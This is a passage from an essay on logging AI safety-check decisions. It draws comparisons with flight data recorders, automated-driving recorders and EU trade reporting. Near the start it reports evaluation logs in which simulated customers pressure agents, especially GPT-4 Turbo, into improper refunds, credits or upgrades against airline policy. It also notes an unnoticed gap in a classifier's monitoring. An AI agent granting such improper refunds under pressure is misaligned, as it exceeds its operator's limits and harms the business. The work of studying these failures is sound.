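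The logs also showed a weakness that a company choosing between models on scores alone would have missed. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but these customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

One objection is that the work relies on language models to read long logs, and these models can make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a finished log is easier than completing the task, and they recommend testing the automated labels against human ones. Anthropic's first search shows why such testing matters, because its AI agents missed an entire group of transcripts. For rare and dangerous events, Kirgis and colleagues recommend focusing on avoiding missed cases, because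 people can quickly check and discard a few false alarms.

The paper calls for logging formats that work across different tools. It says logs should include the grader's input, marking instructions and decision, which amounts to a decision record for evaluations. A grader that wrongly fails an agent is hard to catch from the result alone, and the paper cites a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate one model by 16%. Several of its authors work for organisations that make log-analysis tools, so they have an interest in their wider use, although a shared format would also make it easier for customers to switch tools.

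They do not want everyone to adopt one tool immediately. They think the current variety is useful for a while because it avoids settling too early on a poor approach. They expect developers to object on grounds of privacy, trade secrets and the risk that published test answers will leak into later models' training. In response, they propose anonymising the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

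### Which obstacles a schema would remove

The main obstacles in these cases differ in how far a shared schema would help:

| Obstacle | Would a shared schema remove it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluation tools log the same step in different formats | yes |
| Companies count incidents differently | only with shared definitions and the size of each search |
| A form has no place for a verdict | yes, if regulators adopt the field |
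| Nobody reviewed the logs | no, though automatic searches would be cheaper |
| A check was off or did not run | only if the record also shows that it should have run |
| A company withholds the evidence | no |
| Reviewers can't tell what a model believed | no |

When a safety check doesn't run, the failure may go unnoticed for a long time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The discovery led the company to revise an earlier rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. If a filter writes a record only when it runs, such a gap looks like a period with few blocked requests.

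A shared schema could help here if the company also counted the requests that should have gone through the filter. If there were 10 million requests in a day but only 9 million verdicts, someone should find out what happened to the other million. The two counts need to come from separate systems, as with the shop's log and the payment company's ledger.

Access is harder to fix, because a company can keep excellent records and still refuse to share them. Both of METR's November reports depended on data that Anthropic had agreed to share, and Anthropic then controlled what METR could publish. A standard could specify what an auditor should receive, such as every verdict from a given month and a list of any redactions, but someone with authority over the company would have to require it to provide those records.

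## Flight data recorders

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has the authority to decide what every airliner must record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that investigates accidents, gets the recordings after a crash. An airliner carries two recorders, often called black boxes. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude and speed, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and other sounds in the cockpit.

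### The list of parameters

eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* (2026), part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists 91 parameters. Each parameter is a quantity or signal that a recorder has to store. The minimum depends on the age of the aircraft:

| Date of manufacture | Parameters required |
|---|---|
| up to October 11, 1991 | 18 or 22, depending on the equipment on board in 1996 |
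| after October 11, 1991 | 34 |
| after August 18, 2000 | 57 |
| after August 19, 2002 | 88 |

Boeing 737s built after August 18, 2000 also have to record parameters 88 to 91. Many entries apply only "when an information source is installed", so an airline doesn't have to add a sensor to fill a field. For several groups of aircraft, the recorder also has to store readings that aren't on the list if the sensors are already connected and it has room.

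A shared name such as "rudder position" would not make two recordings comparable, because one maker might measure it twice a second and another once a minute. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane Flight Recorder Specifications* (2012), known as Appendix M, therefore gives most parameters four properties. The range is the span of values that the recording has to cover. The accuracy is how far the sensor's reading may be from the true value, the sampling interval is the time between readings, and the resolution is the smallest change that the recording can show. These are the entries for the rudder, the movable surface on the tail that swings the nose left or right, and for the ground proximity warning, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground:

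| | Rudder position (no. 17) | Ground proximity warning (no. 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Range | full range of movement | "warning" or "off" |
| Accuracy | within 2°, unless the aircraft needs better | none given |
| Sampling interval | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
| Resolution | 0.2% of the full range | none given |

If a rudder can swing 30° to either side, its full range is 60°, and the recording has to show a movement of 0.2% of that, or 0.12°, even though the reading itself may be 2° off. This is sensible, because an investigator often cares more about when the rudder started to move than about its exact angle. The FAA later shortened the interval between readings, and aircraft built since December 6, 2010 have to record the rudder eight times a second.

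The ground proximity entry is closer to the shop's problem because the alarm is a safety check. It compares measurements such as height and rate of descent with built-in limits, and the recorder stores the result once a second. Appendix M doesn't require the recorder to store the limits or the software version. But the same recorder holds the aircraft's height above the ground, its speed, and the positions of its flaps and landing gear, so an investigator who has the alarm's manual can work out whether it should have sounded. The recorder also stores the pilots' control movements and the aircraft's response as separate parameters. Appendix M requires the times of the recorded data to agree to within one second, so the investigator can match the alarm's result with the measurements behind it and what the crew did about it.

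The entry also shares some weaknesses with the AI formats. It has no value for a failed alarm, so "off" might mean that the alarm detected no danger or that it wasn't working. The alarm has several modes for different kinds of danger, and Appendix M calls for a combination of signals that can distinguish them, but allows a single signal for all modes if the recorder is short of space.

Appendix M has a more detailed entry for the collision avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend away from another aircraft. The recording has to show the status of four outputs, including "up advisory" and "down advisory", and the appendix refers to an existing industry specification for them. The FAA could borrow these values because equipment makers had already agreed on them. OpenTelemetry has no stable list that a regulator could borrow in the same way for AI verdicts.

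### Two crashes that the recorders could not explain

The list used to be much shorter. In simplified terms, rules from 1987 required 6, 11 or 17 parameters, depending on the aircraft's age or design, as the FAA explained in 1988. The 11-item list in eCFR's *Flight data recorders* (2023) includes the control column or the surface that pitches the nose up and down, but nothing about the rudder.

On March 3, 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, crashed on its approach to Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. Its recorder stored five parameters: altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and the times when the pilots used the radio. On September 8, 1994, USAir flight 427, another 737, crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. Its recorder stored 11 parameters, according to a 1999 NTSB statement. Neither recorder stored the position of the rudder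 or of the pedals that control it.

The USAir data showed that the aircraft had turned and rolled violently, but not why. According to AVweb's *USAir 427*, US Airways (formerly USAir) wrote in its submission that all parties seemed to agree that the rudder had swung fully left. Either a pilot had pressed and held the left pedal, or the mechanism had moved the rudder against the pilots' commands. Boeing, in its own submission, called the recorder data "inadequate to prove definitive events".

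The NTSB had to answer the question indirectly. According to its report *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999), specialists studied the pilots' speech and breathing on the voice recording, analysed the background thumps, and examined how hard a pilot can push a rudder pedal. The NTSB also ran computer simulations, flew tests through another aircraft's wake, and took apart hardware from dozens of planes. After four and a half years, it concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder opposite to the pilots' command. FAA (2022) reproduces the supporting findings, including that the evidence on human performance did not support a crew holding full left rudder for more than 20 seconds until impact.

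Recordings of pedal position and rudder position might have settled the matter in days. If they had shown the right pedal pressed while the rudder was deflected left, they would have pointed to the valve. Even pedal position could mislead, since a malfunctioning rudder may push the pedals back against the pilot's feet, so it is also useful to record the force on the pedals. In the shop's case, the pedal corresponds to the gate's "deny" and the rudder to the payment. An investigator with a record of only one has to infer the other.

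In February 1995, before issuing its final report, the NTSB urged the FAA to require every 737 to record sideways acceleration, the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the main control surfaces by the end of that year. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) adopted the parameters but not the deadline, which would have grounded many aircraft and might have forced airlines to refit each 737 twice. The rule gave airlines until August 2001 to upgrade most existing airliners. It also introduced the longer lists of 57 and 88 parameters for new aircraft, and gave manufacturers three and five years respectively to prepare.

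Manufacturers raised objections that AI vendors could easily repeat:

- AVRO, a maker of regional jets, complained that the FAA seemed to have written the list around one type of aircraft with a small number of accidents. The FAA replied that all aircraft have these functions.
- ATR, which makes propeller aircraft, put the cost of changing its design at $100,000 per aircraft, before counting the time out of service.
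- Embraer argued that on aircraft with mechanical controls, investigators could derive the pilot's input from the position of the control surface. The FAA answered that derived values can involve too many variables to establish a cause.

The FAA acknowledged that the new recorders were expensive and that the safety benefit might not be immediate. Its answer to Embraer is convincing because the USAir 427 investigators had spent years deriving what a sensor could have measured. But AVRO's complaint was partly right, because some of the facts investigators wanted were specific to the 737. In 1999 the NTSB asked for several more measurements, such as the commands of the yaw damper, which makes small automatic rudder corrections, and the status of the standby rudder system (an FAA document includes the recommendations). The rule now includes both, but only for 737s, and the deadline was February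 2011, almost 20 years after the United crash.

### Many layouts, each with a key

Appendix M specifies what a recording of the rudder has to show, but not where the recorder stores it. A recorder writes a continuous stream of numbers, called words. In its comments on the FAA's 1996 proposal, Embraer said that existing recorders stored 64 to 128 words a second and that 88 parameters would need 256. The position of each parameter in this stream, and the scale that turns the stored number into degrees or feet, vary from one aircraft type to another. Two aircraft with the same rudder angle might store it like this (the numbers are invented):

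```
                     AIRCRAFT A               AIRCRAFT B
position in stream   word 23                  word 41
stored number        3413                     853
scale                0 to 4095                0 to 1023
meaning of scale     30° left to 30° right    30° left to 30° right
rudder angle         20.0° right              20.0° right
```

For aircraft A, the calculation 60 × 3413/4095 − 30 gives 20.0°. Without the scale, 3413 could stand for almost any value. Someone who looked for aircraft A's rudder position in word 41 would read a different parameter.

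The airline therefore has to keep documents that explain how to convert the stored numbers. The rule also requires a comparison between recorded and actual values at enough points to cover the whole range. For example, a technician could move the rudder to known angles and note the number stored at each. One set of documents can cover several aircraft of the same type with the same recorder installation.

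Aviation thus uses many documented layouts instead of a single format. This let the FAA add parameters to thousands of older aircraft without making airlines replace every recorder with an identical one. But a raw file is unreadable without the document that describes its layout. That is tolerable when a few specialist laboratories decode recordings after accidents, but it would be a nuisance for an auditor comparing a hundred companies every month.

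The EU's AI Act also relies on documentation, requiring each provider to describe its log structures, but it has no equivalent of Appendix M's list of required parameters. A decoding key can translate Docker's `AUDIT_DECISION_DENY` and Bedrock's `detected` into common terms because both products log these results. It can't supply a threshold that a vendor never logged, just as it couldn't have recovered the rudder angle from USAir 427's recorder, which didn't record it. Agreeing on which facts to log is therefore more urgent than agreeing on their layout.

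Documented layouts would also be harder to manage for AI systems than for aircraft. An aircraft's recorder installation can stay the same for years, whereas an AI vendor may change its software every week. Each release could need a new documented layout, and each record would have to identify which one applies.

### Two hours of sound

Flight recorders are built to withstand crashes because a recording is useful only if it survives. Each flight data recorder must also carry a device that helps searchers find it under water. USAir 427's recorders remained readable although the impact broke the aircraft into small fragments.

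A more ordinary danger is that recorders overwrite old data. Flight data recorders have to keep the last 25 hours, but most US voice recorders have had to keep only two. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, but its voice recorder kept running and recorded over the sound of the emergency, because no crew member or mechanic pulled the circuit breaker in time to cut its power.

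The loss of the cockpit voice recording mattered because the pilots had struggled to communicate. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains that when they took off their oxygen masks, noise from the mask microphones kept them from hearing each other or air traffic control. The recording would have been direct evidence of what each of them said and heard. AIN's *FAA SAFO Recommends Operators Save CVR Recordings* (2026) reports that the NTSB blamed the airline's procedures for the loss.

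The loss was also predictable. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two waiting aircraft, the first at a height of about 100 feet. The recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was. In 2018, the NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders and listed 14 events since 2003 in which recordings had been lost. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more, according to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

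The European Union has required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft since 2021. Congress ordered the change for US airlines in May 2024, and the FAA issued its own, wider rule in February 2026. An August notice, FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, gives the current dates:

| Aircraft | 25-hour recorder required |
|---|---|
| New airliners | if built on or after May 16, 2025 |
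| Other new aircraft of 27 tonnes or more, with up to 29 seats | if built on or after February 2, 2027 |
| New aircraft below 27 tonnes, outside airline service | if built on or after February 2, 2029 |
| Existing airliners | by May 16, 2030 |

The last two groups of new aircraft are included only if older rules already required them to have a voice recorder. Until an airline replaces its two-hour recorders, it depends on someone remembering to pull the circuit breaker before the recording is overwritten. The FAA alert *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (July 2026) recommends, but does not require, that airlines put this step in their manuals.

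Adding memory later costs much more than including it from the start. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder adds at most $5,209 to the price of a new aircraft, whereas replacing an old recorder costs about $25,000. Replacing the recorders on all 23,273 existing aircraft in the FAA's count would cost about $582 million. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft, which would reduce the total to about $338 million at the same price per recorder.

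AI logs face the same danger whenever an operator deletes them on a schedule. Anthropic could find its January break-in seven months later only because it still had the transcripts. A fixed retention period also suits some harms better than others. Twenty-five hours is long enough when someone reports a frightening landing the next morning, but a rejected job applicant may need the records to be kept for years.

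The Alaska investigation also lacked a record from Boeing's factory. Workers there had opened the panel to give access for a repair, which meant taking out four bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection after the panel was closed. Nobody created the record or put the bolts back, and the aircraft left the factory without them. Neither more memory in the cockpit recorder nor a better form could have supplied the missing record. Zhao and colleagues describe the same problem of completeness for agents.

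### Learning from a recording without punishing the crew

Pilots' unions opposed the longer recordings. The union at Atlas Air told the FAA that the recordings would "significantly infringe upon the privacy rights of pilots" (Claims Journal, 2024). Other objectors feared that employers would misinterpret conversations from earlier, unrelated flights, or that pilots would censor themselves and stop sharing information they needed to fly safely.

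The FAA went ahead, partly because the law already limits what it can do with a recording. A rule in the eCFR bars it from using the voice recorder in any action to fine pilots or take away their licences. But the FAA cannot control what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back, and one pilots' union objected that other countries use recordings in criminal cases. The rule on flight data, unlike the one on voice recordings, does not ban using the data for punishment.

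Even an automatic recorder needs such protection, because someone has to report an incident and save the recording before the recorder erases it. The FAA describes cases in which an aircraft flew several more legs before anyone reported what had happened on the first. A crew that expects punishment has a reason to delay the report until the two hours have passed.

Reports of near misses depend even more on trust, because often only the people reporting them know about them. On October 28, 2026, the FAA finalised an order that protects information shared voluntarily through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry, and generally exempts it from public-records requests. The FAA thought that participants might otherwise withhold information (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless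 conduct or substance abuse, and the FAA may still publish combined or anonymised findings.

The Alaska case gives some support to this reasoning but doesn't prove it. None of the factory workers said they knew who had opened the panel. Some told the NTSB they feared being seen as troublemakers if they spoke up, while others felt comfortable raising concerns. The NTSB planned a wider survey of Boeing's staff but dropped it after a long strike, and it drew no conclusion about the company's safety culture.

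A decision record that names the employee who left the refund gate in monitor-only mode would raise the same issue. The shop's investigator needs the name to find out why it happened, but managers could also use it to fire the employee. If they do, the next employee may be less willing to write down the real reason for a change. Aviation keeps the detail in the record and restricts some of its uses. Applied to AI, this approach would protect staff who make honest mistakes, but it should not let a company hide its own failures from a regulator.

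### Where the comparison fails

There are few types of airliner, and each stays in service for decades. Appendix M has 19 footnotes, most of which allow different values for particular aircraft models. The Airbus A330, for example, may record its rudder once a second instead of twice. Regulators can negotiate such exceptions individually for a few dozen aircraft models, but not for every company that connects a language model to a payment tool.

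Each country also has one main aviation regulator, and these regulators work from common international standards. An airline can't put an aircraft into service without the regulator's approval, so a recording rule takes effect before the aircraft carries passengers. The shop didn't need approval to give its agent a refund tool. The shop may answer to several authorities for data protection, consumer rights and payments, but none of them is responsible for the agent as a whole.

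Aviation investigators have a legal right to the evidence, whereas METR reads what an AI company agrees to show it. After a serious accident that ends a flight, the airline has to remove the flight data recorder and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if the NTSB asks. The NTSB is independent of the FAA and can criticise it, as it did in the Alaska report.

Flight recorders log the rudder's position at least once or twice a second, even when nothing is happening, so a gap in the data is obvious. A safety check on an agent writes a record only when there is something to check, so a gap may mean that the check failed to run or that there was nothing to check. An operator can reduce this uncertainty by having the check regularly signal that it is working, though the signal would not show that every request had passed through the check.

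The hardest difference to overcome is that most of the 91 parameters are physical quantities or equipment settings. A technician can hold the rudder at 20° and check that the recorder stores 20°. Vendor A's score of 0.62 can't be tested this way, because an email has no true amount of prompt injection. Even the ground proximity warning, the closest thing on the list to an AI verdict, concerns a danger that an investigator can measure afterwards from the recorded height and speed. An AI record can preserve the email and the exact classifier so someone else can repeat the judgment, but people may still disagree about whether it was right.

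## Recorders in automated cars

Some cars can drive themselves on motorways and hand control back to the driver when conditions no longer suit the software. After a crash, investigators need to know whether the driver or the software was in control. UN Regulation 157 therefore requires these cars to carry a data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD. Unlike a flight recorder, which mostly stores physical quantities, the DSSAD stores decisions, such as the software's decision to hand over control.

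The regulation comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and took effect in January 2021, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that 59 countries and other parties applied it by June 2025. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed for long periods without further commands from the driver (UK Vehicle Certification Agency, *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*). Drivers can activate these systems only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic.

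### Sixteen occurrences

The regulation, in the version that UNECE published with its first major amendments, lists 16 occurrences that the DSSAD has to record. For two of them, it also has to record a reason from a fixed list:

| Occurrence | Permitted reasons |
|---|---|
| Activation | none |
| Deactivation | off switch; steering; accelerating or braking while holding the wheel |
| Transition demand | planned event; unplanned event; driver unavailable; driver absent or unbelted; system failure; driver braking; driver accelerating; driver using the indicator |
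| Reduction or suppression of driver input | none |
| Emergency manoeuvre: start, end | none |
| Start of a minimum risk manoeuvre | none |
| Detected collision | none |
| Trigger of the crash recorder | none |
| Severe failure: of the system, of the vehicle | none |
| Lane change procedure: start, end, abort | none |
| Intentional lane crossing: start, end | none |

A transition demand is a signal for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop. In an emergency manoeuvre, the car brakes or swerves to avoid an imminent collision.

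The recorded reasons distinguish similar cases. For example, braking turns the system off if the driver is holding the steering wheel, and the recorder stores a deactivation. If the driver isn't holding the wheel, braking triggers a transition demand instead, presumably because nobody is ready to steer.

The system may also weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause a collision. The recorder then stores "reduction or suppression of driver input", so an investigator can see that the driver's command and the car's response differed. In an AI record, separate fields for a safety check's verdict and its enforcement would likewise show when the two differed.

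Each entry has a date and a time, given to the second and accurate to within one second. The software version in the car at that moment must also be identifiable, and manufacturers can identify it by a number that links the software to its official approval.

The list is closed, but the UN can amend it. Five of the 16 occurrences, on lane changes and lane crossings, were added in 2022, when UNECE's experts settled the rules for cars that change lanes by themselves (GlobalAutoRegs has the record of their meeting). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2023) describes a later proposal to clarify that "abort" in one of the five refers to the lane change manoeuvre and not to the whole procedure, which also includes signalling. Without that clarification, one manufacturer could have logged an abort whenever a car cancelled its indicator, and another only when a car pulled back from the next lane, so their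 totals would not have been comparable.

### A driver who fell asleep

Suppose a driver activates the system, falls asleep, and wakes only after the car has begun to slow down. The recorder would store something like this:

```
DATE        TIME (UTC)  OCCURRENCE                      REASON
2026/03/12  16:02:41    activation                      none
2026/03/12  16:31:07    transition demand               driver unavailable
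2026/03/12  16:31:19    minimum risk manoeuvre begins   none
2026/03/12  16:31:24    deactivation                    steering override

Software identifier for all four entries: 0042
```

These entries show that the software was in control for almost 29 minutes and that the driver took about 17 seconds to respond to the demand. An investigator can interpret the entries without knowing who made the car.

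The list still lacks some useful facts. It has no entry for the warning that the car must give an unavailable driver before or when it issues the transition demand. This warning can start up to 15 seconds before the demand, so the driver may have ignored it for longer than the record suggests.

The code "Driver unavailable" is also ambiguous. The system judges availability from several signs, and the paragraph that the code refers to also covers cases where the system can monitor fewer than two of them. The code could therefore mean either that the driver was asleep or that the camera couldn't see the driver's face.

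Times to the nearest second are too coarse for some crashes. If a driver grabs the wheel just before an impact, the automated system's deactivation and the collision could have the same recorded time. The recorder must then show which came first, so an investigator would know that the driver was in control at impact, but not whether the driver had a tenth of a second to react or most of a second.

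### Storage and access

When the recorder is full, new entries replace the oldest. The regulation sets no minimum capacity, but according to a footnote, UNECE's working party was considering 2,500 entries, or about six months of use at roughly 14 entries a day.

In cars and vans, the entries must remain retrievable after an impact as severe as those in the UN's crash tests. Investigators must also be able to read them if the car has lost main power. They read the entries through the standard diagnostic socket that garages use, and the manufacturer must provide instructions. The regulation calls for "adequate protection against manipulation" but doesn't require signatures or hash chains.

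To save space, the recorder may leave out most routine lane-change entries. For example, it has to keep the start of a lane change only if a serious event such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre follows within 30 seconds, or if the driver overrides the system within five seconds. An AI operator could copy this by holding full prompts for a short time and saving them if a later check finds a problem. This would work for the refund, where the gate returned "deny" seconds after the email arrived, but not for a hiring agent whose victims may complain a year later.

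The regulation's best protection against missing records is that the car can't start driving itself unless the recorder signals that it is working. If the recorder fails during a journey, the car has to tell the driver to take over at once. Shaw's gate fails open by default, but a shop could apply the car's rule to refunds and pay none while the recorder was down.

Because a working recorder could still store the wrong data, the car's official approval includes a check on the recorder. The approval form has a box for whether the recorder's performance was satisfactory after the driving tests. No authority runs a comparable test on an AI safety filter's logs before the filter goes on sale.

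### Why cars also need a crash recorder

Many cars already have an event data recorder, or crash recorder, which keeps a few seconds of data from around an impact, such as speed, braking and the sudden change in speed during the crash. An EU rule requires the recorder to mark a failed sensor as failed rather than leave its entry blank.

Suppose the software reaches unexpected roadworks at 110 km/h and the car hits a barrier. The two recorders might contain this:

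```
SECONDS    DSSAD                                CRASH RECORDER
−5         transition demand, unplanned event   110 km/h, brakes off
−3                                              110 km/h, brakes off
−1         deactivation, steering override      108 km/h, brakes off
 0         collision; crash recorder triggered  sudden loss of speed
```

An investigator with only the crash recorder might blame the driver for not paying attention and never braking. The DSSAD shows that the software was driving until the last second and had given the driver four seconds' notice. But it contains no speed or braking data, so on its own it would show that the driver was in control at impact but not how little the driver could have done.

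Regulation 157 lets an investigator download the DSSAD entries from the 30 seconds before the trigger together with the crash data. Both recorders share the trigger, so it links their records as a correlation ID would link records from several vendors' filters. If privacy law forbids dates and times in the download, the car gives the number of seconds before the trigger instead.

Crash recorders miss many incidents. They typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so hitting a cyclist may leave no record, according to Chen and Hynd (2025) in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report for the British government. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) points out that US rules did not require crash recorders to store whether automation was on. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024)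 concludes that, for cars that can do all the driving for a time, a crash recorder isn't enough to determine responsibility without a DSSAD.

### What the car perceived

The short list works well for finding out who was in control and why control changed, but is of little use for finding out why the software drove badly. Suppose the car runs into a stationary lorry. The DSSAD would show an activation, then nothing for 40 minutes, then a collision. An investigator could conclude that the software was in control and made no recorded attempt to avoid the lorry. The record would not show whether the sensors missed the lorry or the software misclassified it as a road sign.

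A transition demand attributed to an "unplanned event" explains little, because the event could be heavy rain or a missing lane marking. A bare "allow" from Vendor A's filter has the same limitation.

An earlier proposal for robots would have recorded much more. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka argued that robots and other autonomous systems should continuously record their sensor data and relevant internal status, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. They called the box "ethical" because it helps hold people accountable, though it makes no moral judgments. In *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* (2018), Veitas and Delaere proposed a recorder for automated cars that would save enough data to reconstruct the exact situation around an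 event. They thought the same technology could extend to robots and AI in general.

In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues published, for discussion, a draft open standard for social robots, such as companions for older people. It covers sensor data, the robot's movements and its control decisions. No regulator appears to have made it compulsory. Regulators could impose the DSSAD more easily because they already had to approve each type of car.

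### The 2026 rules for fully automated driving

UN rules have since moved some way towards the richer record. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026. The new Regulation 185 covers vehicles from cars to lorries and buses, and the parallel Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States that don't approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers must fit a DSSAD and report on how their vehicles perform on the road.

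The forum had endorsed guidance on the recorder a year earlier. The revised version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, keeps the time-stamped events and adds a continuous series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision. The measurements include the vehicle's motion and sensor data.

Two proposals from early 2026 went further. In February, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain proposed changes to how the recorder handles "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). In April, the UN's recorder group agreed to make images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The forum changed the recording rules again before the June vote, so these details may also have changed.

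Images and the list of detected objects are most useful together. If a lorry appears in the image but not in the list, the software failed to recognise it. If it appears in both, the investigator should look instead at how the software chose its route and speed. An investigator of an AI filter likewise needs both the email, which corresponds to the image, and the score, which corresponds to the detected object.

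The new rules also let the recorder keep its data on the vehicle or elsewhere, but people must be able to retrieve it through an interface that follows a public standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Storing the data off the vehicle could protect it from a fire. But if the manufacturer runs the servers, it would hold the evidence in cases where it may be liable. In Britain, as Chen and Hynd explain, a DSSAD record showing that the software was driving would make the company behind the system liable instead of the person on board.

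The guidance also says that the vehicle's display should show when the automation was turned on and off. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most car makers in the US market, objected that this could expose private information such as locations. It also complained that the draft gave "authorized entities" access to the data without defining them or the legal process they would have to follow. Both complaints are reasonable, and the second applies equally to any requirement that AI companies share decision records.

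The Alliance also worried that lawyers could obtain the records in US lawsuits, which could create "an unprecedented legal burden on manufacturers". This is a weaker argument against the recorder, since part of its purpose is to establish responsibility, but it helps explain why a company might not volunteer such records. The Alliance still urged the United States to vote for the rules.

There is little public evidence of how useful DSSAD records are after real crashes, and no published investigation appears to have depended on one. UN documents list recommendations from a 2021 Tesla accident in Paris, but under proposals for changing crash recorders rather than DSSAD (GlobalAutoRegs). The case for the added data rests largely on hypothetical crashes. Chen and Hynd asked collision investigators which data were essential and which were only desirable, checked the list against existing industry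 standards, and worked through plausible incidents to see what each item would contribute. This is a sensible way to choose fields, but it can't show how often a real recorder would omit a field that an investigator needs.

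## Financial transaction reporting

Investment firms in the EU send regulators a report of each trade in shares, bonds and many other products, normally by the end of the next working day, whereas investigators read the recorder of a car or an aircraft after something has gone wrong. The Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR) requires these reports, and regulators use them mainly to look for market abuse, such as insider dealing. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which works with the national regulators that receive the reports, counted about 9.2 billion MiFIR transactions for 2025 in its *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026).

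Finance is therefore a good test of whether many competing firms can fill in the same record billions of times a year. They can, but it took fixed meanings and formats for every field, automatic rejection of faulty reports, and years of regulators following up with individual firms.

### One trade in 65 fields

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) lists 65 fields for a MiFIR report and gives the content and format of each. Firms send the reports in a common template that follows ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages.

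Suppose a firm's trading algorithm decides to buy 500 shares with the firm's own money, and a second algorithm chooses where to buy them. The main fields might look like this (the values are invented):

```
NO.  FIELD                              VALUE
 1   report status                      NEWT (new)
 2   firm's reference number            20260312000417
 3   exchange's transaction code        0012345678
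 4   firm that executed the trade       its LEI
 7   buyer                              the same LEI
16   seller                             LEI of the clearing house
28   date and time                      2026-03-12T09:14:02.118204Z
29   capacity                           DEAL (own account)
30   quantity                           500
33   price                              41.20
34   currency                           EUR
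36   venue                              XPAR
41   instrument                         its ISIN
57   investment decision within firm    MOMENTUM7
59   execution within firm              ROUTER3
```

An LEI is a 20-character code for a company or other legal entity, and an ISIN is a 12-character code for a share, bond or other instrument. Both come from international standards, so a bank has the same LEI in every firm's reports, and a regulator can find all its trades with one search. If a client is eligible for an LEI, a firm may not carry out a reportable trade for the client until it has one. AI vendors do not lose business in this way when they leave out a policy identifier.

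People also have codes. Where a country has no suitable national number, firms build a code from the person's nationality, date of birth and the first five letters of each name, so two firms would give the same person the same code without ever being in contact. For example, an Austrian called Max Ott, born on May 4, 1980, has the code `AT19800504MAX##OTT##`.

The definitions are detailed. It is clear who the buyer of a share is, but not who the buyer of a swap is, because a swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments. The buyer of an interest-rate swap is defined as the party that pays the fixed rate, and the buyer of a currency swap as the party that receives whichever currency comes first in alphabetical order. The alphabetical rule has no economic meaning, but it ensures that both parties report the same buyer. A common AI record would need similar rules, for example on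 whether a filter that deletes a card number from a reply has allowed the reply or changed it.

The format also records why a value is missing. A price can be `PNDG` (not yet known) or `NOAP` (not applicable). A firm that can't determine whether a client is selling borrowed shares enters `UNDI`, for "information not available". These codes avoid the ambiguity in OpenAI's moderation scores, where a 0 can mean that the model never checked the image. Another field has codes for waivers, which exempt some trades from the usual duty to publish prices in advance. A similar field in an AI record could mark a check as monitor-only.

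### Naming the algorithm

Fields 57 and 59 are there because, as the European Commission explains, a person or an algorithm may be responsible for market abuse. If a trader made the decision, the firm enters the trader's personal code. If an algorithm made it, the firm enters a name of its own choosing, up to 50 characters long, under three conditions:

- The name is unique for each set of code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm.
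- The firm uses it consistently for that algorithm or version.
- It is unique over time, so the firm can't give a retired algorithm's name to a new one.

In AWS's example of a content filter, the policy kept its identifier after the threshold changed. The EU's conditions are stricter, but they allow a name to belong to a "set of code or trading strategy", so a firm could argue that it may rewrite the code and keep the name as long as the strategy is the same.

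A regulator also can't tell from the name `MOMENTUM7` what the algorithm does and has to ask the firm, but can use the name to collect every trade by that algorithm and look for a suspicious pattern. If each AI safety check had a name like this, the shop's investigator could find every other refund that the same version of Vendor B's gate had checked.

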